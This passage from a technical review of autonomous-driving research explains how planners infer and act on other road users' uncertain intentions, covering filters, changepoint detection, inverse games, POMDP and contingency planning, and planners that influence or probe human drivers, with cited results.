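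The filter also assumes that each frame is independent evidence given the driver's intention, although a car's speed barely changes in a twenty-fifth of a second. Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumptions hold only approximately. Counting nearly the same observation many times tends to make a belief overconfident, which is a reason to check the filter's probabilities against how often lane changes actually happen. When a well-calibrated filter gives an 80% chance of a lane change, one should follow about 80% of the time. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 5.6 percentage points for the classifier version, and a correction fitted afterwards reduced it to 2.2. Before the correction, lane changes were much more common than predicted when the filter put their probability between 20% and 40%. Errors in this range matter because a planner may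 accept a risk of that size.

### Finding the moment of change

Changepoint detection looks for the moment when a driver's behaviour changed and infers the current intention only from what the driver did afterwards, instead of letting old evidence fade gradually.

*Multipolicy decision-making for autonomous driving via changepoint-based behavior prediction* (Galceran, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) starts from seven hand-written programs, called policies. Three are for ordinary roads (follow the lane, change left and change right), and four are for junctions (turn left, turn right, go straight and yield). The input is the last 30 seconds of a nearby car's positions and speeds, measured by laser scanners.

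The method divides this history into segments and assigns a policy to each. To test whether a policy π explains the segment from time s to time t, the software simulates that policy from the start of the segment and measures how far the real car strayed from the simulated path. The score is

log p(observations from s to t | π, best settings) − ½ · k · log(t − s)

where k is the number of adjustable settings in the policy. The second term stops a flexible policy from winning merely because it can imitate anything. The method then finds the most probable combination of changepoints and policies. It also takes into account how long a segment usually lasts, so the chance of a switch depends on the time since the previous one. This is more realistic than a constant h, since a driver who has just started a lane change is unlikely to drop it in the next tenth of a second.

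The output is a probability for each policy, based only on the latest segment. If a driver followed the lane for 25 seconds and then began to move left, those 25 seconds no longer lower the estimated probability of a lane change.

Galceran and colleagues tested the method on 67 recorded tracks: 18 of cars following a lane, 20 of lane changes and 29 at a four-way stop. Given half of a track, it identified the right policy more than 85% of the time. With less than 30%, it performed poorly because several policies still fitted. Half a track is rather late for a planner, since a car's intention is already obvious when it is halfway through a left turn.

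An autonomous car used the method on a real road in a single passing scenario. It waited behind a slower vehicle while another occupied the centre lane. When the vehicle in the centre lane began to move further left, the autonomous car pulled out.

The planner can therefore detect that a driver has stopped yielding, but it doesn't account for the possibility that a driver who is yielding now might stop yielding later. When it simulates the next ten seconds, it assumes that every other car follows one policy throughout, except that a car can return to following its lane after completing a lane change. Galceran and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of their approach.

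Another weakness of a fixed list of policies is that the probabilities add up to one even if the driver is doing something that isn't on the list. Galceran and colleagues therefore added an anomaly test, which flags a vehicle if no policy fits its history well or if the best-fitting policy keeps changing. The test correctly flagged two bicycles that crossed the junction from the pavement and a bus that made a very wide turn. However, six examples (these three and three normal cars) are too few to estimate how often the test would raise false alarms, and the planner did not yet become more cautious when it found an anomaly.

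### Tracking the manoeuvre and the position together

A planner needs to know where a car will be in two seconds, as well as whether its driver means to turn. Huang and colleagues, whose 2019 paper compared the two overtaking scenes described earlier, track the driver's manoeuvre and the car's position together. They call the combination a hybrid state because the manoeuvre is one of a few discrete options, while the position varies continuously. A "manoeuvre clock" records how far through the manoeuvre the driver is.

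They began by having several people drive a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, to demonstrate each manoeuvre. Their software aligned the recordings in time and calculated the average position and the spread at every step. The result is a kind of tube through space, narrow where everyone drives alike and wide where people differ. If the last w observed positions are o₁ to o_w, the fit of manoeuvre M at clock time i is

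p(o₁, …, o_w | M, i) = ∏ⱼ N(oⱼ; μ_M[i − w + j], Σ_M[i − w + j])

Here N is the bell-curve density, and μ and Σ are the tube's average position and spread at each step. The planner multiplies this fit by its previous belief and normalises the result to get a probability for each manoeuvre. To look ahead, it applies the switching probabilities at each step and takes the likely positions from the tubes. The number of possible futures grows quickly, so the planner discards any with a probability below 0.0001, which removes about 90% of them.

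In the left-turn test, an oncoming car either drove on or slowed down to yield. The method identified the manoeuvre correctly in 96.19% of cases, and its prediction of the car's position 4.8 seconds ahead was off by 2.02 metres on average. In a lane-change test, it was correct in 98.5% of cases, because sideways movement makes the manoeuvres easier to tell apart. The position error was slightly larger, at 2.23 metres, because confusing a lane change with driving straight puts the predicted position in the wrong lane.

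Most of the mistakes in the left-turn test occurred when a driver who was going straight on slowed slightly and the method classified this as yielding. A cruder planner, which turned as soon as the oncoming car braked harder than a set threshold, made the same mistake much more often and turned safely in only 82.1% of trials. Huang and colleagues' planner turned safely in every trial, and was slightly faster on average, because it could keep collecting evidence until the estimated risk was below 0.1%.

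This method lets a driver's intention change during an encounter, both in the past and in the forecast. Each switch has a condition that depends on the other car's position. But the recogniser doesn't take the autonomous car's behaviour as an input, so it can't represent a driver who yields because the autonomous car has started to turn. The accuracy figures don't show how long the method takes to detect a change of intention. The test drivers used the same kind of demonstrations that produced the tubes, so real drivers' intentions would probably be harder to recognise.

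### Working backwards from motion to a goal

Both previous methods need a list of manoeuvres. A planner can instead use game theory to infer what a driver wants. A game-theoretic model takes each driver's objective and calculates how they would all move, assuming that each responds as well as possible to the others. In an inverse game, the planner observes the motion and looks for the objective that would explain it.

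Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, apply this to a junction where an oncoming driver will either turn left or go straight on. Each driver is assumed to minimise

Σₜ [ ‖pₜ − goal‖² + 0.1·‖uₜ‖² + 400·max(0, d_min − dₜ)³ ]

The first term is the squared distance from the driver's position p to their goal, the second penalises hard steering and acceleration u, and the third grows steeply when the distance d between the cars falls below a minimum. The unknown is the other driver's goal.

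Solving many such games while driving would take too long, so Jain and colleagues train a neural network beforehand. One part compresses the observations into a short list of numbers with some uncertainty attached, and another turns those numbers into a goal. A game solver then calculates how the cars would move if that were the goal. Training adjusts the network until the calculated motion matches the observed motion, so the recordings don't need labels for the drivers' true goals. On the road, the car uses the network without the solver. It feeds in the other car's positions and headings over the last 15 time steps, and optionally a camera image, and gets 1,000 possible goals in about 7 milliseconds. If 600 of them lie to the left, the probability of a left turn is about 60%.

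The obvious alternative is to take whichever goal best explains the motion, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate. This fails early in the encounter. Until the other car reaches the junction, many goals explain its motion equally well, so the choice among them is nearly arbitrary, yet the planner treats it as certain. Jain and colleagues ran 1,500 simulations. In the most dangerous group, where the other driver turned left and got there first, the collision rates were:

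- 0% for a planner that used the whole range of possible goals;
- 0.78% for one that used only the most probable goal;
- 17.05% for one that used a maximum-likelihood estimate;
- 17.83% for one that ignored the other driver's motion and drew a goal at random from those seen in training.

So a planner that watched the other driver but ignored its own uncertainty did hardly better than one that didn't watch at all. This is strong evidence for keeping a belief rather than a single guess, but it is weak evidence about human drivers because Jain and colleagues tested none. The same type of game solver that trained the network also controlled the simulated opponent, and real people may not respond as well as possible to one another.

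Each simulated driver kept one goal for the whole encounter, so the method includes no probability of switching goals. It could still follow a change of goal to some extent, because it makes a new estimate at every step from only the last 15 steps. But it would adapt slowly while those steps mixed old and new behaviour, and its forecasts assume that the current goal will last.

### What slowing down can mean

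Suppose an autonomous car is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, which slows slightly. The driver may be yielding, or may be about to turn right into the same side road, where the two cars would meet. The driver may also have glanced at a phone and eased off the accelerator without deciding anything.

If the planner considers only "yield" and "go", a slight slowing raises its belief in "yield" from 50% to 75%, using the earlier figures of a 60% chance of slowing under "yield" and 20% under "go". If it also considers "turn right", with a 60% chance of slowing and equal starting probabilities for all three, the same observation leaves "yield" and "turn right" at 43% each and "go" at 14%. Further slowing makes "go" less likely, but the planner needs evidence other than speed to distinguish "yield" from "turn right", because slowing is equally likely under both.

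The road layout can rule out an intention before the driver does anything. If there is no side road, the planner can drop "turn right", and the probability of "yield" returns to 75%. Galceran and colleagues use a road map this way to work out which routes are open to each car.

The weighing step can also use the car's indicator. Suppose 70% of drivers who are about to turn right indicate, and 5% of the others have the right indicator on by mistake. If the oncoming car is indicating right, the probability of "turn right" rises from 43% to 91%. If it isn't, the probability falls only to 19%, because 30% of drivers who are about to turn right don't indicate. *The PREVENTION Challenge* (2020) lists the indicator among the main cues to a lane change but notes that some drivers switch it on only after they have started changing lanes. By then, it mostly confirms what the car's motion already shows.

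Jain and colleagues measured how much a perfectly reliable cue would help. In one set of simulations, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight on, with colour standing in for indicators. Adding a camera image cut collisions with left-turning cars that arrived first from 1.57% to 0%. In another set, the other vehicle was sometimes a truck, which a height limit prevented from turning left. With the image, the planner immediately ruled out a left turn by a truck, whereas without it the planner steered away from trucks that would not cross its path.

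Surrounding traffic can help predict a manoeuvre before the driver shows any sign of it. A driver closing in on a slow truck, with a free lane to the left, will probably pull out soon. In the motorway study by Kılınç and colleagues, adding the neighbouring cars made the classifier version more accurate, especially for predictions several seconds ahead. The bell-curve version became less accurate because it couldn't handle so many inputs.

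Information about neighbouring cars can mislead if it is incomplete. When another vehicle hides a neighbouring car, simple software may record the space as empty. Kılınç and colleagues compared two ways of filling such gaps. With 80% of the neighbour data missing, the classifier version's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 92.0% when they filled the gaps with "no car there", but only from 94.5% to 94.1% when they carried forward the last known values.

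Distraction is harder, because it affects how a driver carries out an intention as well as which one they have. In *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*, Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues asked 39 people to identify objects on the road in an online game. Doing arithmetic at the same time slowed their answers by 364 milliseconds on average. Participants played the part of someone inside an autonomous car, so the figure may not carry over to drivers in other cars. If it does, then for about nine camera frames a distracted driver who meant to yield would look like one who didn't. Pant and colleagues treat attention as a separate hidden state that can change over time, and a planner could track it alongside intention in the same way.

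Head and eye movements are also ambiguous. *PFL-LSTR* (2023), a study of three drivers on an American interstate, reports that drivers sometimes look around as they would before a lane change and then stay in their lane, which leads to false predictions. One remedy is to check whether several weak cues agree. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) compares the direction in which a car is drifting with the direction it is pointing, and checks whether there is a lasting gap on that side. It also looks for signs of hesitation that a simple record of completed lane changes leaves out, such as a drift towards the line followed by a return to the middle of the lane, or a gap that opens and then closes.

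Sometimes no cue is available. In another simulation by Jain and colleagues, one car follows another along a single lane, and the method estimates how fast the rear driver would like to go. If the front car is slower, the rear driver has to match its speed, so the estimate stays almost as broad as it was before any observations, as it should. Preferred speed is a trait, but an intention is just as hard to infer when the driver has had no chance to act on it. The driver behind may be waiting to overtake or content to follow, and the planner has to choose its next move without knowing which.

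## Choosing an action while the other driver's intention is uncertain

Suppose the tracking software puts the chance that the driver in the merge will yield at 60%. The planner still has to use that estimate to choose a speed and a steering angle. Solving the full POMDP would give the best choice, but much of the computation goes into handling uncertainty about positions and speeds, which the car's sensors measure quite well. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues avoid most of this computation with a mixed-observability model, which treats whatever the sensors can measure as known and keeps probabilities only for the driver's intention.

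### Hiding only the intention

The model is built in two stages. The first produces a separate motion model for each intention. A pedestrian's intention is the place they are walking to, and the motion model gives the probability of each next step towards it, including steps to keep clear of the car. Engineers can write these models by hand or calculate them by solving a smaller decision problem from the pedestrian's point of view. In the second stage, before the car sets off, a solver combines the motion models into one problem and works out what the car should do for each position, speed and belief about the pedestrian's intention. On the road, the car only has to look up an action and update its belief with Bayes' rule.

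Keeping a belief over the intention alone reduces computation because that belief is much smaller. Suppose the car can be in 100 different states, the other road user can also be in 100, and there are four possible intentions. A standard belief then has 100 × 100 × 4 − 1 = 39,999 independent numbers, while a belief over the intention alone has three. The solver must repeat its search for each of the 10,000 visible situations, but searching a three-dimensional space that many times takes far less computation than searching a 39,999-dimensional space once. The advantage shrinks if other parts of the state are also uncertain, for example when the sensors measure positions poorly.

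Bandyopadhyay and colleagues compared this planner with one that kept the same belief about a pedestrian's goal but always acted on the most likely goal. They ran 4,500 simulations per setting and tuned the rewards so that both planners took about the same time. At a zebra crossing with no noise in the car's motion, the most-likely-goal planner came dangerously close to the pedestrian in 4.8% of runs and the mixed-observability planner in none.

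One of these runs shows why the results differed. For the first five seconds, the path along the pavement and the path over the crossing were the same, so the belief was split almost evenly between them. The most-likely-goal planner held its speed, and a second later, when the pedestrian was clearly crossing, the car could neither stop nor get past in time. The mixed-observability planner had hedged by accelerating at the five-second mark, which took the car past the danger point whichever way the pedestrian went.

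The benefit was smaller when pedestrians moved more erratically. In a narrow lane with the most erratic pedestrians, the rate of dangerous encounters fell only from 4.0% to 3.2%, and the average time rose from 18.4 to 21.9 seconds.

In a second test, the car crossed an intersection with no signals while another driver approached. That driver might be distracted, oblivious, impatient or opportunistic. The planner did almost as well as one that knew the driver's type from the start, and planners that assumed the wrong type usually did badly.

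### What it is worth to look first

The merge shows why the car has to combine its belief about the driver's intention with a forecast of what it will learn. Suppose committing to the gap earns 10 points if the driver yields and loses 40 if the driver goes first, while dropping back earns 0. The car can also creep towards the line, which loses 1 point but reveals the driver's intention with 90% accuracy before the car has to decide.

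| Plan | If the driver means to yield | If the driver means to go first | Average when the chance of yielding is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 10 | −40 | −10 |
| Drop back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Creep, then decide | 8 | −5 | 2.8 |

In the last row, if the other driver means to yield, the car reads the reaction correctly 90% of the time and earns 10. Otherwise it drops back and earns nothing, so the total is 9 − 1 = 8. If the driver means to go first, the car misreads the reaction 10% of the time and loses 40, so the total is −4 − 1 = −5.

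Creeping is useful only because the car decides what to do next after observing the driver. Creeping and then always committing would be worth −11 points, and creeping and then always dropping back would be worth −1. If the car waits to decide, it sees the driver appear to yield in 58% of cases. Its belief in "yield" then rises to 93%, and committing is worth about 6.6 points on average. In the other 42%, the belief falls to 14% and the car drops back. A planner that must fix its whole sequence of movements in advance can do no better than 0, however accurate its belief is.

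The solver that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use stores its results in much the same form as the table, where each row lists one plan's reward under each intention. The car weights each reward by its current belief in that intention, adds up each row, and follows the plan with the highest total. In this example, it should drop back if the chance of yielding is below about 38%, commit at once if it is above about 95%, and creep in between. If the car couldn't creep, it should commit from 80% upwards, so the chance to look first raises the threshold for committing immediately.

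If creeping reveals the other driver's intention with accuracy a, its value is 22a − 17, so it beats dropping back only when a is above 77%. The example assumes that creeping doesn't change that intention, which is rarely quite true on a road.

### Searching while the car drives

A planner that calculates everything in advance needs to know the scene's layout beforehand, and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues could handle several pedestrians only by planning for each one separately. Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, instead let a golf cart search for its next action as it drove across a university plaza. One program chose a path through the less crowded areas. Another chose three times a second whether to accelerate, brake or hold a steady speed along that path.

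The speed planner searches a tree of possible futures. The tree starts from the current belief and branches alternately on the actions the cart could take and the observations that might follow. The full tree is too large to search because there are about 10³¹ possible observations at each step, even with positions rounded to half a metre. Bai and colleagues used DESPOT, which draws a limited number of scenarios from the belief. Each scenario fixes where the pedestrians are heading and how every random event will turn out. The tree then contains only the branches that these scenarios reach, and the planner searches it for a third of a second, exploring promising branches first.

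DESPOT undervalued information on the Light Dark problem described earlier, but this matters less on the plaza. The model assumes that pedestrians ignore the cart, so they reveal where they are going whatever the cart does.

In one drive, a pedestrian who seemed to be heading for a doorway slowed down and stopped to make a phone call. "Standing still" soon became the most likely intention, but the cart kept slowing because there was still a substantial chance that the person would walk on. It accelerated once the probability of "standing still" was high enough. Although the forecasts inside the search assumed that goals never change, the tracker could follow the change because it always gave every goal at least a small probability.

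Bai and colleagues also ran more than 10,000 simulated trials comparing the tree search with a simple controller that reacted to the distance of the nearest pedestrian. The tree search cut the share of near misses from 1.9% to 0.4% and the average journey from 48 to 39 seconds. Because the simple controller made no forecasts, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from branching. The simulated pedestrians replayed recorded movements and could not react to the cart.

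### Junctions and narrow gaps

*Towards autonomous navigation of unsignalized intersections under uncertainty of human driver intent* (Sezer, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2015) applies the mixed-observability model to merging at a T-junction. The planner was less likely to have an accident than an existing rule based on the time to merge, and it got through the junction sooner. The researchers also ran it on a real autonomous vehicle among human drivers.

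*Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Hubmann's doctoral thesis written with BMW, tests branching more directly. It compares a planner that branches on later observations with one that must find a single trajectory that avoids a collision in every possible future. In the simulated test, the autonomous car wants to turn left from a side road onto a main road. A car coming from the left may continue straight across its path or turn off before reaching it. Another car is approaching from the right, so the chance to pull out won't last.

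The single-trajectory planner slowed for both routes that the first car might take and missed the opportunity to pull out. The branching planner also slowed nine seconds into the run, but only slightly, to keep both options open. By twelve seconds the first car was clearly turning off, and the autonomous car pulled out. It drove almost as it would have if the planner had been given the first car's route from the beginning. Hubmann got similar results at a larger junction with three other cars and ten possible routes between them.

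The thesis also covers a lane change into dense traffic, which is very similar to the creeping example. The hidden variable is whether each driver in the next lane will brake to let the car in. The planner chooses among nine combinations of acceleration and sideways movement once per second for ten seconds, so there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences, even without counting the other drivers' responses. It samples a small fraction of them, guided by a rough plan that ignores uncertainty.

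In the simulation, no gap in the next lane was large enough to enter safely unless a driver made room. The autonomous car first pulled alongside the gap in front of one driver, who did not brake. The estimated probability that this driver would cooperate fell, so the car slowed down and tried the gap in front of the next driver. That driver braked after ten seconds, and the car changed lanes a second later. Trying one gap and then another followed from the value of finding out who would yield, and was not programmed as a manoeuvre.

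The simulated drivers ran on different software from the planner's driver model, which makes this a fairer test than the freeway studies, where both used the same formulas. But it was a single run, so it shows the behaviour but not how often it works. The planner's estimate of when a cooperative driver would brake was based on recorded lane changes, and it classified 84% of test cases correctly. Drivers yielded in about 74% of the recorded examples, so if the test cases had the same mix, always predicting "yield" would have been right about 74% of the time.

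### Simulating a few complete policies

A planner can choose its own action from a short list of policies, like those Galceran and colleagues used to recognise what other drivers were doing, instead of searching through billions of sequences. *MPDM* (multipolicy decision-making), by Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues, takes this approach. Each policy already includes the small adjustments that keep the car in its lane and at a safe distance. The planner simulates the next ten seconds under each policy that is currently possible, including how nearby cars would respond. It scores the outcomes for progress, comfort and lane choice, and runs the best policy until the next decision. Three policies require three simulations, and the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of policies.

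Cunningham and colleagues tested the method on a real car, which overtook a slower, human-driven vehicle in 14 trials on a closed track. They tested merging only in simulation. When the planner simulated how a driver would slow down for a car pulling in ahead, it merged into a gap that was initially too small. Without these simulated reactions, it waited for two more cars to pass. The driver in that simulation slowed down exactly as predicted because the planner and the simulated traffic used the same policies with the same settings.

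This version's main weakness is that it assigns a single policy to each of the other cars and treats it as known. In the merge, it would treat the 60% chance of yielding as a certainty, score "commit" at 10 points and go ahead, although the true average score is −10. The changepoint method that Galceran and colleagues later added supplies probabilities instead. Even then, the planner can creep and then decide only if engineers have listed a policy for doing so.

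### Keeping a way out

Contingency planning is a way to postpone a decision that requires less computation. The planner prepares one trajectory for each way the situation might develop and requires all of them to start with the same movements. It also checks that the car could still stop safely if none of the trajectories could be followed.

In Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023), in *Decision-theoretic MPC*, the planner handles two manoeuvres, A and B, and minimises

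total cost = w_A · cost(shared start, then A) + w_B · cost(shared start, then B)

The weights w_A and w_B are the probabilities of the two developments. If the other driver is equally likely to yield or go, the shared start is a compromise that suits both. As one development becomes more likely, the start shifts to suit it better, so the car doesn't switch abruptly from one plan to another.

The fallback is full braking, which Taş and colleagues chose over swerving because a swerve might take the car into an area its sensors can't see. When the car must be able to stop before a conflict point, the planner calculates the uncertainty in the stopping position from the errors in measured position, speed and braking. It then keeps the chance of overshooting below a set risk. For example, if the stopping position has a standard deviation of half a metre and the accepted risk is 1%, the car has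 to aim to stop about 1.2 metres before the conflict point.

A fallback can change which action is best. In the merge, committing has an expected value of −10 points because a mistake loses 40. If the car could still brake and return to its lane, losing only 5 points, the expected value of committing would rise to 4.

Taş and colleagues tested their planner on a real car at a T-junction where the car had right of way. A human driver approached too fast to stop comfortably, as if about to ignore the right of way, and braked at the last moment. The autonomous car slowed enough that it could still stop, then accelerated again once the other driver was clearly yielding. The researchers report that this worked in every run. The other car transmitted its own position and speed by radio, so the test did not include perception errors.

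This kind of planning gets only part of the benefit of branching. In most of the tests, the shared start lasted just 0.4 seconds, after which each trajectory continued as if the car knew which development was taking place. The planner repeats the calculation at every step, so in practice it can postpone its decision for longer. But it doesn't estimate how much the car would learn from each possible movement. Taş and colleagues call this passive information gathering. The car uses information that arrives anyway, but it wouldn't give up a point to creep forward and get more.

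### Forecasts that depend on the car's plan

In the merge example, the 60% chance of yielding may depend on what the car does as well as on the driver. A plan-conditioned prediction forecasts others' movements separately for each plan the car is considering. It estimates P(others' movements | the past, the car's plan), whereas an ordinary forecast estimates P(others' movements | the past). Hubmann makes plan-conditioned predictions with hand-written rules, as do Cunningham and colleagues. At junctions, for instance, Hubmann assumes that a driver slows by an extra 1.5 m/s² if the autonomous car would reach the point where their paths cross between one and five seconds before the driver. Other planners use a neural network trained on recorded traffic.

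Such forecasts can make a planner too aggressive, and even a small error in them can turn a good decision into a bad one. Committing is worth 2.5 points if the driver has an 85% chance of yielding when the car starts to move over, but −2.5 if the true chance is 75%.

Time is another difficulty. A planner may want to compare more than a thousand trajectories, and running a large network once for each of them takes too long. INTERACT, which Distelzweig and colleagues presented in September 2026, gets round this by assuming that other drivers respond to the broad manoeuvre a car is making and not to its exact path. Distelzweig and colleagues call these manoeuvres "intents", but they are the autonomous car's own options. The method has four steps:

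1. The planner combines the lanes on the map with five target speeds and selects five trajectories that are as different from one another as possible. These are the anchors.
2. A prediction network called SMART forecasts how everyone else would respond to each anchor. SMART builds its forecast in half-second pieces, like a language model adding one word at a time. At each step, the software replaces the network's guess about the autonomous car with the movement in the anchor.
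3. The planner adjusts each anchor to improve its score for safety, comfort and progress. It tries 24 random variations, keeps the best six, generates new variations around those, and repeats this ten times. A penalty keeps the result close to the anchor, since the forecast is only reliable nearby.
4. The car follows the trajectory with the highest score.

The planner examines about 1,200 trajectories using only five forecasts. Distelzweig and colleagues tested it on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives, and on interPlan, a set of harder, hand-made scenes. The maximum score is 100.

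| Benchmark | INTERACT | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|
| Val14 (1,118 ordinary scenes) | 93.18 | 94.19 |
| Test14-random | 92.48 | 93.01 |
| Test14-hard | 85.28 | 83.00 |
| Dynamic-10 (200 scenes with interaction) | 94.65 | 91.50 |
| interPlan, 80 scenes | 58.29 | 70.87 |
| interPlan, all 335 scenes | 79.11 | 71.31 |
| interPlan, 30 lane changes | 89.07 | 84.53 |

INTERACT differs from its rivals in several ways, so the overall ranking is weak evidence of whether modelling other drivers' reactions helps. Changing only the forecasts is a better test. In the lane changes, replacing the plan-conditioned forecasts with ordinary ones from the same network lowered the score by 4.36 points, mostly because the car made slower progress. On Test14-hard, the ordinary forecasts scored 0.14 points higher. Removing the anchors lowered the score by more than 12 points on both benchmarks, so considering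 several different manoeuvres mattered much more than predicting how people would respond to each.

The lane-change result fits the idea that reactions matter most when the car needs someone to make room. But it comes from only 30 scenes, so a single scene going from a perfect score to zero would lower the average by more than three points.

Two other results show that relying too much on the forecasts can be dangerous. Without the penalty for straying from the anchor, INTERACT made more progress, but its rate of keeping a safe time to collision fell by more than six percentage points on both benchmarks. BIBeR, an earlier planner from some of the same researchers, scored 79.57 on Test14-hard when it relied on reactive forecasts throughout, and 83.00 when it first filtered its plans by assuming that everyone else would keep a constant velocity.

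INTERACT also has no belief about the other driver's intention. It makes one forecast for each anchor, so if the forecast shows the driver yielding to a merge, the planner scores the merge as though the driver were certain to yield. The forecast stays the same while the planner refines the trajectory, so braking a little earlier can't change the other driver's predicted response. Hubmann's planner both keeps a belief and predicts reactions, but only with simple rules and in a handful of simulated scenes.

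### Where these methods break

The number of possible combinations of intentions grows quickly with traffic. Six drivers with three possible intentions each produce 729 combinations, and each combination can develop in many ways. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues kept this manageable on their golf cart by running a separate planner for each pedestrian and taking the most cautious of the recommended actions. That worked with three pedestrians in a car park. With ten, if each planner had an independent 20% chance of recommending a stop at any moment, the cart would be stopping 89% of the time. Bai and colleagues planned for people jointly, but only for the six nearest.

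Extra cars don't always make the problem harder. Hubmann's planner searches only the situations the car can reach, so a vehicle that can't affect the car adds little work, and one that blocks some of the car's options can even shorten the search. Extra manoeuvres are more of a problem for Taş and colleagues, who consider only two. Each further manoeuvre adds a whole trajectory to the calculation and makes it harder to identify which manoeuvres are compatible with what everyone else might do.

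How quickly a planner must decide depends on the vehicle's speed. The golf cart on the plaza decided three times a second and drove at no more than 1.5 m/s, so it moved at most half a metre between decisions. A car at 50 km/h would travel 4.6 metres in the same time. Cunningham and colleagues aimed for about one decision per second, which they acknowledge is too slow for emergencies, so each of their policies must be able to avoid a collision by itself. INTERACT needs roughly a quarter of a second per plan if it processes all five anchors in parallel, and the prediction network takes most of that time.

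Average times can also be misleading. With one simplified model of the car's motion, the solver used by Taş and colleagues usually finished in under 70 milliseconds but took 759 milliseconds in the worst case. A planner that may miss its deadline needs a safe action ready before it starts planning.

More computing power won't help if the model of the driver is wrong, because a more careful search will more reliably choose the action that the wrong model favors. In the merge, suppose the planner's model assumes that creeping reveals the driver's intention with 90% accuracy, but the true figure is 70%. The model predicts an average gain of 2.8 points from creeping, but the actual result is an average loss of 1.6, so dropping back would have been better.

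A change of mind does similar damage. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, Bai and colleagues and Hubmann all look ahead as if each person's intention will stay the same. Suppose instead that the driver in the merge has a probability h of switching, in either direction, between the creep and the moment the car commits. The value of creeping then becomes

2.8 − 25h

A 10% chance that the other driver switches intention reduces the expected value of creeping forward to 0.3, and above about 11% the car should drop back. A planner that assumes fixed intentions would still expect 2.8 and creep forward. Replanning makes up for some of this error if the car notices the change while it can still pull out of the manoeuvre. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues point out that their model could include changing intentions if engineers added a component for how intentions change.

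## Influencing and probing other drivers through the car's own motion

Creeping forward in the merge is less valuable when other drivers change their minds at random. But a driver may also change their mind because the car creeps forward. A car edging towards the line clearly needs the gap, and some drivers who meant to go first will let it in. A planner that accounts for this can choose a movement partly for its effect on the other driver.

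Sadigh and colleagues designed such a planner in 2016. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis, explains how it works.

### Planning through someone else's reaction

Sadigh starts from a game in which the car and the human each pursue their own reward without knowing the other's. Solving this game exactly would take far too much computation, and Sadigh doubts that people solve games in everyday life unless they are playing chess. The planner therefore uses a simpler model, in which the human takes the car's plan for the next few moments as given and chooses the best reply:

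u_H\*(x, u_C) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_C, u_H)

Here x stands for the current positions and speeds, u_C for the car's sequence of steering and pedal commands, u_H for the human's, and R_H for the human's total reward over that period. The car then chooses

u_C\* = the u_C that maximises R_C(x, u_C, u_H\*(x, u_C))

where R_C is the car's own reward. To evaluate any plan, the planner first has to work out how the human would respond to it. This makes the encounter a leader-follower game with the car as leader.

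The human's reward is a weighted sum of simple quantities, such as speed, distance from the middle of the lane and closeness to other cars. Sadigh found the weights by inverse reinforcement learning. People drove in a simulator, and software searched for the weights that best explained their driving as an attempt to earn a high reward. The weights are the same for every driver and never change, so they are traits, and the model does not include intentions.

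The planner improves its plan in small steps, and at each step it needs to know how a slight change in u_C would alter the human's reply. Suppose the car has moved m metres towards the human's lane, and the human chooses an acceleration h. The human would like to hold a steady speed, which means h = 0, but would feel safest braking at 2m. If both wishes count equally, the human's reward is

R_H = −h² − (h + 2m)²

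and the best compromise is h = −m. Each extra metre makes the human brake 1 m/s² harder. Real driving rewards are too complicated to solve by hand like this, but the same rate of change follows from the second derivatives of R_H:

∂u_H\*/∂u_C = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_C

In the small example, both second derivatives are −4, which gives −1 again. The planner adds this indirect effect, through the human, to the direct effect of the car's movement. It carries out the first step of the improved plan and then plans again.

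### Manoeuvres that nobody programmed

In a simulated lane change from a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, a planner that treated the human as a moving obstacle merged behind the human's car. When the planner used a model of the human's response, it merged ahead because it predicted that the human would brake. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) also reports that planning with the response model was more efficient than treating the human as a moving obstacle.

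For other manoeuvres, the researchers added the effect they wanted to the car's reward, and the software computed how to produce it. When they subtracted the square of the human's speed from the reward, the car pulled in front of the human. When they rewarded the car based on the human's sideways position, it blocked two lanes so that the human moved into a third. At an intersection, the car backed up slightly when it was rewarded for letting the human cross first.

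When the car backs up, the simulated human drives on because they already know the car's plan and the way will be clear. The movement looks like a polite "after you", but it gives this human no new information. Planning movements that inform people requires a different model, in which they are unsure what the car will do. Still, these results count against the idea that a planner has to model changing intentions before its interactions can look rich, because fixed weights and a best reply were enough to produce them.

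Sadigh then tested the manoeuvres on ten people with at least two years' driving experience, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. The car's reward covered only its own speed and safety in the control condition, and also included the desired effect on the human in the other condition.

- When the car's reward favoured slowing the human down, drivers' squared speed was lower than in the control condition (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001).
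- When it favoured moving the human left or right, drivers went further in that direction (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001).
- When it favoured letting the human cross first, more drivers did so (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

The F and χ² values compare the effects with random variation, but don't measure how much a driver slowed down. The p-values are tiny partly because Sadigh took many measurements of each person. These p-values are good evidence that the manoeuvres affected these ten drivers, but ten is too few to tell how other drivers would react. The drivers also faced no risk of injury, and each encounter involved only one human driver.

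The intersection result is the most interesting of the three because the waiting driver could have stayed where they were. The first two results mainly confirm that people avoid collisions, since a driver with a car directly in front of them has to brake or steer.

### Moving to find out

One set of reward weights cannot describe every driver. Someone looking at a phone, for example, may not brake as the planner expects when the car pulls in front of them. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) therefore have the planner keep a belief about whether the driver is attentive or distracted. They model the distracted driver by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions. The planner updates its belief with Bayes' rule, assuming that each type of driver is exponentially more likely to take actions that have a higher reward for that type.

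The car's reward at each step includes a bonus for becoming more certain:

r = H(b_t) − H(b_t+1) + λ · r_goal

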